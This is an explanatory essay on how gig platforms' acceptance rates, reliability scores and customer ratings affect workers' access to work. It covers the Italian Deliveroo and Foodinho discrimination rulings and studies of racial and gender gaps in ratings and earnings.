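*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) is a qualitative study of how Uber and Lyft drivers responded when algorithms assigned their work and evaluated their performance, and how they used online forums to make sense of the software. A driver who learns about the rules on a forum can adapt to a rule that the company never announced or that doesn't exist.

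A nine-month study of Uber drivers by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark followed in 2016. According to Wang's summary, it found that Uber controlled drivers indirectly by withholding information from them. Uber's 2019 offer to show trip details to drivers with an 85 percent acceptance rate fits that description, since Uber had the same details for other drivers' trips but withheld them.

The most detailed account of how people respond to a score they can't decipher is Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021), which draws on more than three years of interviews, archival data and observations as a registered user of a labor platform for freelancers. Nearly all freelancers there had close to five stars, so the ratings barely helped clients choose. The platform replaced them with a score whose criteria it kept secret. In *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021),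 on the Marxist Sociology Blog, Rahman writes that when a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some stayed the same, and some fell although the freelancer couldn't find anything wrong with the project. Even the most successful freelancers couldn't work out why.

Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their responses depended partly on how much they relied on it for income and on whether their scores had fallen. Those who needed the platform and had lost points risked suspension by trying to persuade clients to deal with them privately. Those who didn't need it looked for work elsewhere, although no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

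The platform had a good reason to change its ratings, and secrecy made them harder to game. But secrecy also kept honest freelancers from learning how to improve, and the company earned nothing from deals made off the platform. Visible tiers avoid much of this confusion, but workers then know exactly which number to raise and may raise it in ways that don't improve the service.

Workers also have a lot to lose by ignoring such numbers. Wang cites a 2019 study by Alex Wood and colleagues, who found that freelancers with low ratings got less work because of how platforms rated and ranked them, and that some risked losing their livelihoods. The drivers who told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides to protect their ratings were under similar pressure.

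### What the score comes to measure

These adaptations can cause objective drift even if the formula never changes. Uber advises couriers who want a higher acceptance rate to go offline when they don't want requests. Suppose two couriers have each accepted 80 of 90 requests. One goes offline at ten. The other stays online until midnight, receives ten more requests and accepts three. The second courier has made three more deliveries but has an acceptance rate of 83 percent, compared with 89 percent for the first.

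The seven refusals delayed customers, but probably by only seconds each, and Uber would have needed someone else for those orders if the courier had gone home. An acceptance rate that ranks the first courier higher measures how well people use the offline button as well as how dependable they are.

Higher tiers can also make it easier to keep a high score. In New York City, Gold and Platinum couriers at DoorDash can pause offers from certain stores without affecting their acceptance rate. Suppose 10 of every 100 offers come from a restaurant that keeps couriers waiting. A courier who refuses those 10 and accepts 70 of the other 90 has a rate of 70 percent. A courier who pauses the restaurant and accepts the same 70 offers has a rate of 78 percent, because only 90 offers count.

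Acceptance rates can also reflect which drivers are able to absorb a loss. Suppose Gold status brings a driver 5 percent more on $800 of weekly fares, or $40, and one more refusal would take the driver below the threshold. The driver then gets a request that would lose $8 after fuel. Refusing it saves $8 but could cost $40 for each week without Gold, so the driver has a good reason to accept, and accepting looks dependable to the platform. A colleague with an older car might lose $15 on the same trip and be short of cash that week, and would look less dependable for refusing.

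Punctuality scores may encourage speeding. DoorDash sets expected delivery times using traffic, speed limits and other data, and it says it excuses some delays that couriers can't control. It also adjusts the times regularly, based partly on how long deliveries take. If many couriers ride faster to protect their on-time rate, the expected times could become shorter, and couriers who haven't sped up would start to be late. Factoring in speed limits should limit this effect, and it's unclear whether it happens in practice. Uber's driving score counters the incentive to speed by taking speeding, hard braking and phone handling into account.

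### Does priority reward dependable service?

Uber defends its use of acceptance rates by arguing that refusals make riders wait longer, delay food deliveries and force other drivers to travel farther to the pickup. DoorDash says couriers who provide exceptionally good service should be rewarded. Instacart says it decides access to batches only by job-related criteria and never by protected characteristics.

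The case is convincing for cancellations and completion rates, because the customer is already counting on the worker who accepted. It is weaker for acceptance rates. A refusal can be a sensible response to a bad offer, particularly if the app hasn't shown the driver where the trip goes. The platform can also reduce the delay from refusals in other ways, such as sending the offer to several drivers at once.

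In its *DashPass Highly Rated Dashers Benefit Terms & Conditions*, DoorDash promises some paying subscribers that their orders are more likely to go to top couriers, whom it describes as having a customer rating of at least 4.7 and a completion rate of at least 95 percent. This suggests that DoorDash thinks customers value these qualities. The description doesn't mention acceptance rates, but they may play a part, since Platinum couriers are among those who qualify.

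Order counts have little to do with dependability. An Instacart shopper with 90 perfect orders in a quarter ranks in a lower tier than one with 300 acceptable ones. Experience may improve the quality of the work, but 90 orders is a fair amount of experience, and the shopper's lifetime total would measure it better. Counting orders per quarter mainly rewards people for working more, which may be what the company wants. Instacart's criteria are job-related in that sense, but they can still disadvantage people who have less time to work.

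### Punishment or a quiet hour

Workers who decline an order and then get no offers for an hour may conclude that the app is punishing them. If a courier receives three offers an hour on average and they arrive at random, the chance of an hour with none is about 5 percent. In a 40-hour week, that is about two hours without an offer, even if the platform treats everyone the same. If the courier declines half of all offers, one of those hours will typically follow a refusal.

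Under DoorDash's published scoring rules, a courier is unlikely to be punished for a single refusal unless they are right at the edge of a tier, because one offer in 100 changes the acceptance rate by at most one percentage point. However, the rules don't rule out a separate prediction inside the dispatch system that reacts faster than the visible rate.

Interviews and forum posts are good evidence of what workers believe and how they act on it, but they can't establish whether the belief is right. Rahman found that freelancers who thought they had worked out the algorithm had trouble confirming their theories, because the algorithm had changed or colleagues had seen it behave differently. Glovo's unexplained rating is a rare case in which inspectors checked a suspicion against the system itself.

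Company figures on the benefits of tiers can also mislead. Uber said that couriers in Gold and above typically earned more than those in Green. According to a footnote, their higher hourly earnings are partly due to their acceptance rate. A courier who accepts more offers spends less time waiting and could well earn more per hour online even without priority, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the tier.

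Researchers with access to platform data could compare couriers just above and just below a threshold. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that some couriers just above it will have accepted bad jobs to get there. Another possible comparison is between Instacart workers in Seattle and those in other cities. Instacart doesn't use tier-based priority in Seattle, which it attributes to city labor requirements. Differences in demand between Seattle and other cities would complicate the result.

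Uber may already have better data, because it gives some new couriers a week of Gold status they haven't earned. If it chose them at random, it could compare their offers and earnings with those of other newcomers to measure the effect of priority, at least for new couriers.

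## How reliability criteria penalize illness, care, religion and strikes

A score that counts missed sessions or recent orders falls when a courier stops working, whether for a holiday, illness or a strike. Two Italian courts have ruled that a platform can break discrimination law by treating all these absences alike. One case concerned Deliveroo's reliability and participation scores, and the other Glovo's excellence score. Branches of the same three unions in the CGIL confederation brought both cases in their own name.

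### Why the law covered self-employed couriers

Deliveroo's contracts described its couriers as self-employed. In its order of December 31, 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna didn't have to decide whether that was right, because discrimination law applied either way. Under a 2019 Italian law, self-employed people who deliver goods in towns through a platform have the same protection against discrimination as employees, including in their access to the platform. Legislative Decree 216/2003, which puts the EU's Directive 2000/78 into Italian law, also covers them.

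Discrimination law became a more dependable tool for the unions than the law against anti-union conduct. According to Purificato, a Florence court held in February 2021 that unions couldn't use the anti-union conduct law against Deliveroo, because that law refers to an "employer" and the couriers weren't employees. A Milan judge took the opposite view the next month, in a case about shoppers.

Like the directive, the 2003 decree covers religion and belief but doesn't mention union activity. The Bologna judge, Chiara Zompì, relied on a January 2020 ruling by the Corte di Cassazione that "belief" includes union membership and participation in union activities. The court argued, among other things, that lawmakers wouldn't have listed belief separately from religion if they had meant only religious convictions.

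Purificato agrees with this reading but reports that the scholars Puccetti and Tosi disagree. They also argue that couriers protest more effectively by all logging in and refusing to work than by staying away. Purificato replies that couriers invented this tactic because platforms had made ordinary strikes difficult. The Corte di Cassazione's joint chambers confirmed the broad reading of "belief" in July 2021, in a ruling that the Tribunale di Palermo later cited.

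Deliveroo also objected that the unions hadn't shown that any couriers were members. The judge considered such proof unnecessary because the decree lets representative organizations sue over collective discrimination when they can't directly identify the victims. In this case, the victims were all the couriers who had joined a strike or might want to. Foodinho tried a similar argument in Palermo, where it said that eight of its couriers belonged to one of the three unions and none to the other two, but that argument also failed.

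### What a missed session could cost

Deliveroo's only witness, Martino Madelli, testified that the 15 percent of couriers with the best statistics could book hours first, the next 25 percent second and everyone else last. Antonio Prisco, a courier who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. He estimated that he could book up to 40 hours a week in the first, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third.

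If those figures were typical, the top 15 percent of couriers would have held more than half of all booked hours, and the bottom 60 percent less than a tenth. One courier's recollection is weak evidence for exact numbers, but Madelli agreed that the first group had more choice, and Deliveroo told couriers on its website that priority improved their chances of getting the sessions they wanted.

A courier who went on strike by staying at home missed the booked session, and their reliability score fell. If the session was on a weekend evening, their participation score could fall too. Deliveroo replied that strikers could log in during the first 15 minutes and then deliver nothing. The judge pointed out that the app checked couriers' locations, so they would have had to turn up for work to strike. A courier who was ill, or at home with a sick child, usually couldn't turn up to log in.

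Couriers could also have canceled their sessions well in advance, but Deliveroo would then have known whom to replace, and the strike would have had no effect. Italian law allows strikes without notice.

The judge found that canceling less than 24 hours ahead could lower a courier's statistics. Deliveroo's website warned couriers of this. Madelli first testified that the timing did not affect reliability, but then explained that a day canceled late counted among the 14 days used for the statistics, and accepted that this could lower participation. Prisco said that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86 to 81 percent and moved him from the second group to the third. By his estimates, he would have lost at least 11 hours of work a week as a result.

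If the groups were fixed shares of couriers, as Madelli said, a courier's score mattered only relative to other couriers' scores. A strike by all couriers would have lowered everyone's reliability and might hardly have changed the ranking. If only one in ten joined, the strikers could fall behind the rest. The system therefore penalized small strikes the most and gave each courier a reason to wait until others had joined. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, testified that couriers had told her union they would lose future work as well as that day's pay if they went on strike.

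### Blindness by choice

The central point of the Bologna order is that the platform "does not know and does not want to know" why a courier misses a session. Deliveroo called this the system's "unconsciousness" and the unions called it "blindness". Judge Zompì held that a platform treats different situations alike when it penalizes a courier on strike the same as one who skips a session for a trivial reason, which is typical of indirect discrimination.

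She applied the same reasoning to couriers who are ill, disabled or caring for a sick child. The order is weaker authority on illness and childcare, because the decree lists neither and the formal finding of indirect discrimination refers to strikers.

Madelli also revealed that Deliveroo accepted only two excuses, an accident that affected consecutive shifts and a system crash. In those cases, staff could use a program that simulated the courier's attendance at the missed session. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could consider the reason for an absence when it wanted to. This was probably the most damaging evidence in the case, since it showed that a less harmful system was possible and that the company already used one.

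Deliveroo never explained exactly how it calculated the statistics. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (Barbera, 2021) argues that a judge could still rule against a largely unknown algorithm because discrimination law focuses on consequences. Under EU case law, a lack of transparency can itself count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence.

Once the unions had presented facts suggesting discrimination, Deliveroo had to prove that its rules served a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. It argued that it could legitimately track missed sessions because the couriers were self-employed. The judge considered this an abstract assertion without evidence. Deliveroo also said that the system benefited couriers as a whole because others could take canceled sessions. The judge replied that the problem was the lack of any way to excuse an absence for a proven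 and legally protected reason, not the incentive to cancel early.

The company's argument that booking was optional didn't help its case either. Prisco had never managed to find a free place without a reservation. Madelli thought bookings were unlikely to fill every place in a zone, but admitted that they could at certain hours.

Because Deliveroo had already dropped the statistics from its booking system, the judge couldn't order it to stop using them. Instead, she ordered the company to publish the decision on its website and in the platform's FAQ section, to pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and to pay the unions €50,000 plus legal costs. The unions had asked for notices in at least five newspapers.

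The €50,000 went to the unions, not to couriers who had lost work. It was meant partly to compensate the unions for damage to their ability to represent couriers and partly as a deterrent. The judge used discretion to set the amount, considering that the practice was nationwide, systematic and public.

### Competing with people who have fewer constraints

The Palermo judgment of November 17, 2023 against Foodinho covers more kinds of disadvantage. The unions challenged every component of Glovo's excellence score except customer ratings.

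Both sides agreed that Foodinho didn't know its couriers' personal circumstances. Judge Fabio Montalto did not consider this proof of neutrality, because the score made couriers compete, and the most productive and available got first choice of working hours. He held that a company that sets up such a competition may not deliberately ignore the differences between the competitors. The score's contribution and high-demand components indirectly discriminated against couriers disadvantaged by disability, age, or their personal or family situation.

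Foodinho argued that the score affected only the choice of slots, not the number of orders a courier received. The judge answered that choosing hours before others is itself an advantage, because it makes organizing one's private life easier.

The company also said that few slots filled up. The judge took this as confirmation that the disadvantage existed, even if infrequent. He noticed, a year before the Garante did, that this argument contradicted the company's defense of its no-show rule.

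The answer about full slots is legally sound, but it doesn't establish how often couriers who booked late lost work. If only one slot in fifty filled up, they would rarely lose any. The Garante's later findings about full slots in Rome and Milan are better evidence of real harm, at least in those cities.

Foodinho's remaining defense was that its rules protected other couriers by giving everyone access to work on objective criteria. But those other couriers competed with the couriers the rules disadvantaged. The judge noted that the company hadn't described any organizational need of its own.

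The unions had also alleged gender discrimination, which the judge's conclusion doesn't mention. A commentary on the case, *Il potenziale discriminatorio multifattoriale dell’algoritmo di Glovo* (De Petris, 2024), nevertheless lists gender among the grounds on which the court found discrimination. De Petris also notes that a separate 2006 law protects people with care responsibilities. But the judge based the ruling on the 2003 decree, which doesn't list family situation, so the finding on that ground has a weaker legal basis than those on disability and age.

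### Weekend dinners and the Sabbath

The unions said that rewarding work at weekend dinnertime disadvantaged couriers with religious observances on Friday (Muslims and Adventists), Saturday (Jews) or Sunday (Christians). Foodinho replied that all couriers could reconcile the work with their faith.

The judge found religious discrimination at least against Jews who keep the Sabbath, because they could work fewer of the high-demand hours. He thought that Muslims and Adventists weren't affected, since those hours were only on Saturdays and Sundays, and that Christians could work on Sundays without breaking the rules of their faith.

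He seems to have been wrong about Seventh-day Adventists, who keep the Sabbath from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday and so are in much the same position as Jews.

The court also didn't consider when the Sabbath ends. In Palermo, it ends before 18:00 in midwinter and after 21:00 in midsummer, so a Jewish courier could work at dinnertime on Saturdays in December but would miss much of the busy period in June. Deliveroo's participation score, which counted Friday evenings from 20:00 to 22:00, would have been a clearer example because those hours overlap with the Sabbath all year, but the unions in Bologna didn't raise religion.

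If the high-demand component rose in proportion to the hours worked, a courier in Florence who worked every Sunday dinner but no Saturday dinner in summer would get 2.5 out of 5 for it. At the component's 17 percent weight, that would lower the total score by about 0.43 points, more than the worst no-show record could.

### Two ways to strike

Foodinho played down the no-show component because it carried little weight. It added that couriers could strike without penalty if they checked in and then refused every order, as they had done until then. Judge Montalto compared this to going to the workplace and refusing to work, and a no-show to staying at home. Both are lawful ways to strike, and the company couldn't choose between them for the couriers.

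Foodinho's proposed way to strike may have led to penalties too. The company told the data protection authority, Garante Privacy (2024), that it never excluded couriers from a slot for refusing work, but its training slides suggested otherwise. Making no deliveries that day could also lower strikers' contribution.

The company also argued that the constitutional right to strike and protection from discrimination are separate matters. The judge agreed, but held that the no-show rule affected both. Couriers express their beliefs by striking, and the rule gave strikers the same penalty as people who were absent without exercising any right.

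The Palermo judgment goes further than the Bologna order. In Bologna, Judge Zompì objected that couriers couldn't excuse an absence by proving the reason for it, which suggests that a platform could comply by accepting excuses. In Palermo, Judge Montalto held that letting couriers declare the reason wouldn't be enough, because they can lawfully strike without announcing it. A platform can't tell an undeclared strike from oversleeping, so any no-show penalty seems unlikely to survive this reasoning.

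### The claim that failed and the remedies

The unions lost on facial recognition. Foodinho required couriers to verify their identity with a photo of their face at least once a day, and it tolerated a different number of failed attempts in each city:

| City | Failed attempts tolerated |
|---|---|
| Padua, Reggio Emilia | 6 |
| Palermo, Genoa | 8 |
| Turin | 17 |
| L'Aquila | 18 |

The unions called this discrimination by geographic origin. The judge accepted that being blocked from booking new slots could harm a courier, but rejected the claim for three reasons. Couriers in different cities don't compete with each other. The limit depended on where people worked, not on where they came from. And it was a proportionate way to stop people from illegally passing on their accounts, which can let gangmasters exploit the people who do the deliveries. Foodinho had based the limits on how many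 such cases it had found. Palermo couriers also had more attempts than those in Padua, which doesn't fit a prejudice against the south.

The judge ordered Foodinho to stop the discrimination he did find and, after consulting the unions, to adopt a plan for removing its effects. The company also had to pay to publish the judgment in one national newspaper, post it for at least 30 days on the courier recruitment section of its website, and pay the unions the full €40,000 they had requested.

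He refused to order an assessment of the impact of Foodinho's automated systems, because he saw no legal basis for it in these proceedings. He also refused to impose a penalty of €500 for each day of delay. He reasoned that removing the discrimination would require the company to substantially rethink its organization, and that an automatic penalty would be too harsh for such a complex task. De Petris finds this reasoning debatable. Without the penalty, the unions had little leverage over timing, since they would have to go back to court if the company was slow. Three months after the judgment, Foodinho was still telling the Garante about planned changes to the score.

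### A ruling without a victim

Foodinho's main objection was that the unions had described no specific incident, named no courier who had suffered discrimination and offered no statistics. It argued that courts shouldn't rule on abstract and hypothetical violations.

Judge Montalto accepted that people who sue normally need a concrete interest in the result. But a 1998 Italian law lets unions sue over collective discrimination even when they can't identify the workers it has harmed. He concluded that the unions had to prove only a real and concrete potential for discrimination. A court would reject only claims about conduct that couldn't plausibly harm anyone.

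The wording of the 2003 decree supports this, since it covers rules that "may put" people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, and statistics are optional. De Petris points out that lawmakers removed the requirement of actual harm from an older Italian definition in 2005, and that the Court of Justice of the EU took a similar approach in *Feryn* (2008). An employer had said publicly that it wouldn't hire Moroccans, and the Court found discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward.

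There is also a practical argument for the rule. A courier who decides not to strike for fear of losing priority never misses a session, so the platform's records don't show the harm. The platform also holds most of the data that would reveal a disparity.

However, a finding of potential discrimination doesn't show how many people a score has harmed or by how much. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that the court had found Foodinho's system "discriminatory against many workers", but the judgment gives no number. It also doesn't compare the scores of older and younger couriers or estimate how many hours couriers with disabilities lost.

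How much this matters depends on the group. No statistics are needed to show that strikers face some disadvantage, because anyone who strikes by missing a booked slot gets a no-show. The conflict with the Sabbath also follows almost entirely from the calendar, although it changes with the seasons.

Whether the criteria disadvantage couriers because of disability, care responsibilities or age is an empirical question. A courier with a chronic illness will probably make fewer deliveries over four weeks than a healthy colleague. A single parent will probably find it harder to work on Saturday evenings, but a parent with a partner may find weekend evenings easiest. Older couriers may be slower on a bicycle, or they may depend more on the income and work longer hours than students do. The judge's assumption about age is plausible, but it needs data more than the assumptions about disability and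 care do.

Even where the direction of the effect is clear, its size is uncertain. A single strike day would usually lower a Glovo courier's score very little through the no-show component. De Petris cites EU case law under which a disadvantage has to be appreciable but need not be especially serious. A small effect can therefore be illegal, so the judgment is not evidence of a large one.

### What a business need might have changed

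Both companies could have defended their scores by proving a business need that met the legal test, but neither seriously tried. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell’ordinamento italiano*, considers this failure central to both rulings. The Palermo case supports that view, since Foodinho won only the facial recognition claim, which was also the only one where it gave a specific reason for its rule.

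Gambardella (2024), a lawyer, argues in *La natura discriminatoria del sistema di valutazione di eccellenza dei rider* that the judge should have weighed the unions' interests against freedom of enterprise, which the Italian constitution protects. Foodinho had invoked this freedom, if only in general terms. Gambardella adds that the no-show rule could also have helped other couriers find work.

De Petris accepts efficiency as a legitimate aim but doubts that Foodinho could have passed the rest of the test. The company could have programmed the system to distinguish protected absences from unjustified ones, so a version that made no allowance even for fundamental rights was hardly necessary.

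Gambardella is right that the judgment would be more convincing if it had weighed the two interests. But the law puts the burden of proof on the company, and a judge can't properly weigh a need that nobody has described. The criticism is strongest for the no-show rule, because an unexpected absence can delay customers' orders and the judgment leaves platforms few ways to discourage it.

The platform could also have a good defense for the high-demand component if it had figures. Suppose a city needs 100 couriers on Saturday evening, and 70 sign up when there is no reward but 95 do when weekend work improves their score. The score would clearly serve a purpose, but the court would still have to ask whether something less harmful worked as well, such as higher pay for those hours, which wouldn't affect who gets first choice on a Tuesday. The score would be hard to call necessary if higher pay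 brought in 93 couriers at a reasonable cost, but the platform would have a strong case if it brought in only 75.

The contribution component would be the hardest to justify, because Foodinho would have had to show that people with more recent deliveries provided better service in the slots they booked. Even then, as at Instacart, a lifetime total might work just as well, and it wouldn't penalize a recent illness.

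Deliveroo's decision to stop using its score is weak evidence that a delivery platform can manage without one, because the company changed its booking system at the same time and published no figures on how this affected the service.

### Direct or indirect discrimination

Both judges explicitly classified the discrimination as indirect. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected trait, and it is much harder for a company to justify. Carinci explains that Italian law generally allows it only when the trait is essential to the job, as when a union requires its officials to share its views.

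According to De Petris, Barbera believes that the Bologna judge could have found direct discrimination. The argument starts from the EU Court's 2015 *CHEZ* ruling, about an electricity company that placed meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. On this view, a rule can discriminate directly if the people who adopt it know or could reasonably foresee its effect on a protected group. Deliveroo's managers could foresee that strikers would miss their sessions.

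De Petris agrees that direct discrimination doesn't require intent, but thinks knowingly using a proxy isn't enough to establish it. The proxy has to be inseparable from the protected trait, as pregnancy is from sex. Missed sessions, delivery counts and weekend hours aren't tied to any one group in this way.

De Petris's view fits the facts better. Couriers miss sessions for many reasons, and Deliveroo refused to excuse illness and childcare as well as strikes. Its two exceptions show that it chose which reasons to accept. This helps Barbera's argument but doesn't show that Deliveroo singled out strikers. The unions alleged that Deliveroo had introduced the system around the time of the first couriers' strikes, in 2017 and 2018. Proof that it had done so to discourage strikes would have made the case for direct discrimination much stronger.

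Classifying the discrimination as direct rather than indirect wouldn't have changed the result in Bologna, since Deliveroo failed to justify its rules anyway. It would matter for a platform that could prove a real business need, because that defense might succeed against a claim of indirect discrimination but would rarely succeed against one of direct discrimination. Carinci labels Bologna a case of direct discrimination in a section heading, but correctly reports in the text below it that the court found indirect discrimination.

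### Appeals and later decisions

Both rulings come from courts of first instance. NIdiL CGIL lists a later decision, dated December 14, 2023, by the Bologna appeal court on discrimination by Deliveroo's algorithm. It is unclear whether Foodinho appealed the Palermo judgment. The Turin court and the Garante, which treated Glovo's score as an automated decision in 2024, took an approach that doesn't depend on whether a courier belongs to a protected group.

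## How ratings and work patterns carry race and gender into allocation

The Palermo court needed only the calendar to see that weekend scoring disadvantages Jews who keep the Sabbath, but showing a disadvantage by race or gender takes more evidence. To show that customers' prejudice costs workers money, researchers have to know how customers rate different groups, what the platform does with the ratings, and how much work follows. They have good data on ratings and some on earnings, but platforms rarely let outsiders see who received which offer.

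### How seven customers can halve a worker's jobs

A customer may intend four stars out of five as praise. The platform averages that rating with the worker's others, compares the average with a cutoff or with other workers' averages, and uses the result to decide who gets offers.

Suppose workers A and B do equally good work and have 100 ratings each:

| | Five stars | Four stars | Three stars | Average |
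|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 83 | 13 | 4 | 4.79 |
| Worker B | 76 | 20 | 4 | 4.72 |

Two hypothetical workers, A and B, differ only in that seven of B's customers gave four stars for work that would have earned A five. If the platform gives 30 jobs a month to each worker with at least 4.75 stars and 15 to each of the others, a 1.5 percent rating gap that puts B below the cutoff halves B's work.

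Across whole groups, the harm depends on where the cutoff lies. Suppose the averages in A's group center on 4.79 and those in B's group on 4.72, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Cutoff | A's group above it | B's group above it | Shortfall in B's group's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 99.8% | 98.6% | under 1% |
| 4.75 | 66% | 38% | 17% |

The customers are equally prejudiced in both rows, but with the lower cutoff, almost nobody's average is close enough for a few missing stars to matter. Instacart's 4.7-star cutoff for its upper tiers and the 4.85 cutoff in Uber's 2024 pilot are both close to the averages in this example.

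Riders' prejudice can also affect dispatch without ratings. Xu and Xu (2020), in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare*, model a market in which riders see their assigned driver and may cancel. The probability of cancellation depends on the demographic groups of both rider and driver. Suppose riders cancel on one driver 10 percent of the time and on an equally close driver 20 percent of the time. For a ride worth 10, a platform that multiplies the value by the chance of completion gives the drivers matching weights of 9 and 8. If there is only one ride, the first driver always gets it. The platform can do this without data on anyone's race, using only each driver's history of cancellations by riders. The model shows how this would work, but not how often platforms use such histories.

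### A platform that replaced its five stars

The best evidence on ratings and pay comes from a home-services platform that suddenly switched from five-star ratings to a thumbs up or thumbs down. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and two colleagues studied the switch in their 2025 *Nature* paper, *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*. Their data covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 customer ratings from the United States and Canada, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*.

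Before the switch, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. The Rotman School of Management's *When star ratings turn sour* reports that white workers got the top rating 86.9 percent of the time and non-white workers 83.4 percent. The platform used average ratings to set each worker's share of the revenue from later jobs, and non-white workers earned an estimated 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

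Individual workers could hardly have noticed the racial gap in ratings. With 100 ratings, chance typically moves a worker's share of top marks up or down by three or four percentage points, about the size of the gap. Detecting the gap with 80 percent probability would take about 1,600 ratings from each group, assuming the ratings are independent.

After the switch, customers gave both groups a thumbs up about 95 percent of the time, according to a research brief by the Institute for Gender and the Economy. Some summaries say the income gap disappeared too, but Rotman and Rice Business report this only for workers who joined after the switch. The pay of longer-serving workers may still have reflected their old star ratings.

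The platform didn't announce the change, so customers and workers couldn't prepare for it. It also seems to have switched everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Another change at the same time could have affected the results only if it affected white and non-white workers differently.

The field data alone cannot establish whether the old gap reflected prejudice. If white workers had done excellent work slightly more often, five stars would have recorded the difference and a thumbs up would have hidden it, so the gap would still have vanished. To address this, the researchers ran online experiments in which participants rated equally good work by workers of different races. On the five-star scale, participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. Such beliefs had less influence when participants rated with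 a thumbs up or down.

The wording of the question may matter more than the number of stars. In one experiment, participants still used the five-star scale but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad, and this also reduced the bias. Katherine DeCelles, one of the researchers, calls this the most interesting discovery, according to the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*. The experiments used invented scenarios, and participants may hide their prejudices when they know they are being studied. The field data don't have that weakness, so the two kinds of evidence are stronger together.

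*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' summary of their own work, notes that they studied only men and that others should replicate the findings. It accepts that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating carries less information than a five-star scale, but argues that little is lost in practice because about 85 percent of customers were already giving five stars.

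The study provides strong evidence on ratings and on pay for the same job, but it doesn't show whether non-white workers received fewer jobs. If the platform had also used ratings to decide who got work, their total loss could have been larger than nine cents on the dollar.

Replacing the rating scale also helps little if the platform magnifies the remaining differences. Glovo's customers already rated with a thumbs up or down, but the platform normalized the results in its excellence score. If two couriers had 96 and 95 percent positive ratings in a fleet that ranged from 94 to 99 percent, normalization would turn those into 2.0 and 1.0 out of 5. With the weight Glovo used in Florence, that difference of one percentage point would leave the second courier's total score 0.33 points below the first's.

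### Ratings and search rank on TaskRabbit and Fiverr

An earlier study, *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (Hannák, Wagner and colleagues, 2017), came closer to observing allocation because it recorded where workers appeared in search results, which affects whom clients see first. The study collected 3,707 worker profiles from TaskRabbit and 9,788 from Fiverr, a marketplace for online tasks such as logo design, in late 2015.

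Neither site listed workers' race or gender, so the researchers paid people to label the profile photos. The labels might not match how workers describe themselves, but customers judge the same photos, so perceived race is the right measure for studying customers' prejudice.

On TaskRabbit, Black workers had slightly lower ratings than white workers with similar records, with averages of 97 and 98 percent positive. TaskRabbit already used a thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale, so having only two options doesn't guarantee equal ratings. The site gave "Elite" status to very active workers with at least 98 percent positive reviews, a cutoff between the two groups' averages. The effect on status was probably limited, though, because the median worker in both groups had 100 percent positive reviews.

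White women had 10 percent fewer reviews than white men with similar experience. The researchers controlled for completed tasks, so the gap may show that customers reviewed women less often rather than that women got fewer jobs.

The gaps looked larger on Fiverr. Black men had 32 percent fewer reviews than white men. The average rating was 3.0 out of 5 for Black workers and 3.3 for white workers, while the medians were 4.6 and 4.8. The averages are so far below the medians apparently because they count unrated workers as zero, so part of the 0.3-point gap in averages may reflect how many workers had any rating. The paper contradicts itself on Asian workers' Fiverr ratings, which are higher in its summary but lower in its regression results.

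The results for TaskRabbit's search engine are harder to interpret. The researchers modeled search position while holding ratings, completed tasks, reviews, recent activity and length of membership constant. Their coefficients imply these odds of appearing higher in the results, compared with white men:

| Perceived group | Odds of a higher position |
|---|---|
| White women | 37% lower |
| Black men | 35% lower |
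| Asian women | 9% higher |
| Asian men | 21% higher |
| Black women | 50% higher |

Black women are at the top of the table, which doesn't fit a simple explanation of prejudice against women and Black workers. The disadvantaged groups also changed from city to city. The same worker could appear in many searches, so the 9,132 observations behind these figures provide less information than 9,132 independent observations would.

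Black workers' lower ratings can't explain the lower position of Black men in this model either, because the model compares workers with equal ratings. The average rating was also only weakly related to search position. Hannák and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have responded to clicks on profiles or given extra weight to negative feedback. They considered deliberate discrimination unlikely. TaskRabbit's ranking was associated with race and gender, but the study doesn't show that biased ratings caused this association.

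On Fiverr, the researchers found no relationship between search position and race or gender. A platform can therefore have biased ratings that do not visibly affect its search ranking.

Later work has strengthened the evidence on customers more than on ranking. Botelho and colleagues added experiments and data on pay. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a 2023 study of an American restaurant chain by Masoud Kamalahmadi and colleagues, which found evidence that customers may discriminate against workers by race and gender. The study covers restaurants rather than platforms, but restaurant managers can also use customer feedback when deciding hours, roles and pay.

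### The gender earnings gap among Uber drivers

A platform can pay men and women differently even if customers treat them the same. *The gender earnings gap in the gig economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the earnings of more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Uber's pay formula didn't consider gender, but men earned roughly 7 percent more per hour.

The researchers attributed the whole gap to three factors. If men earned $20 an hour, women would earn about $1.40 less, with roughly 65 cents of that due to driving speed, 50 cents to experience on the platform and 25 cents to where people drove.

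Faster drivers can start their next trip sooner, and experienced drivers have learned how to earn more per hour. Location mattered largely because of where drivers lived and, to a lesser extent, safety. The researchers found no sign that customer discrimination contributed to the gap, or that preferences for particular hours affected men and women differently.

Cook and colleagues describe Uber as a setting without gender discrimination. They argue that a pay gap can persist in a flexible job with a gender-blind formula because men and women have different preferences and constraints, and because women give up more when they spend an hour away from unpaid work. Their description is reasonable if discrimination means paying a woman less than a man who drives the same trips in the same way.

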